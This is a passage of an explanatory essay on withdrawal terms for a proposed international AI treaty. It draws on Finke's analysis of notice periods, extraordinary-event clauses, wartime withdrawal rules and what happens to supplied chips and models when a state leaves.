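If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks this exception might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members.

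Most governments would want clearer terms for leaving. Finke examined weapons and environmental agreements and found that they mainly set rules for how one state leaves and don't specify conditions that would end the whole treaty. For an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI, Finke recommends letting a party leave because of "extraordinary events", as the chemical weapons convention does. But Finke rates such clauses low on verifiability and notes that parties to other treaties have disagreed about whether a withdrawal was legitimate.

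The proposed notice period for withdrawal is four months. Finke imagines an outside state that has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave the treaty before the newcomer overtook them. The notice period is shorter than in most treaties, falling at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

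The notice period for withdrawing from a clause on military use needs a different calculation, because the parties already have capable models and data centres. If one party announced its withdrawal, the others would need time to install forbidden systems, test them and train their staff. The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's products was about two-thirds complete after some three months, which suggests that this work takes about five months in all. A notice period of six months would therefore be safer than four.

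The rest of Finke's plan is harder to apply here. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it safely. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. This suits a technology whose risks may become manageable. But there is no obvious date at which letting software launch nuclear weapons becomes acceptable, so a ban on that should have regular reviews and no expiry date.

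A state is most likely to leave a clause on military use because of war. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a withdrawing state stays bound until any armed conflict it is involved in has ended. The same rule would stop a state from giving notice during a crisis and using AI to rank targets by the time the fighting peaked. However, no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and the leading AI powers might refuse to be bound during a war, when they would most want to break their promise.

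A supply bargain also has to settle what happens to the supplied goods if a state leaves the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Some states still dispute that the withdrawal was valid, but that dispute did not prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon three years later. An AI treaty could provide that chips and models supplied under it must stay in civilian use after a state leaves, and that the state must return the chips if the supplier asks. Returning a model would achieve nothing if the state had held its weights, because it could keep a copy.
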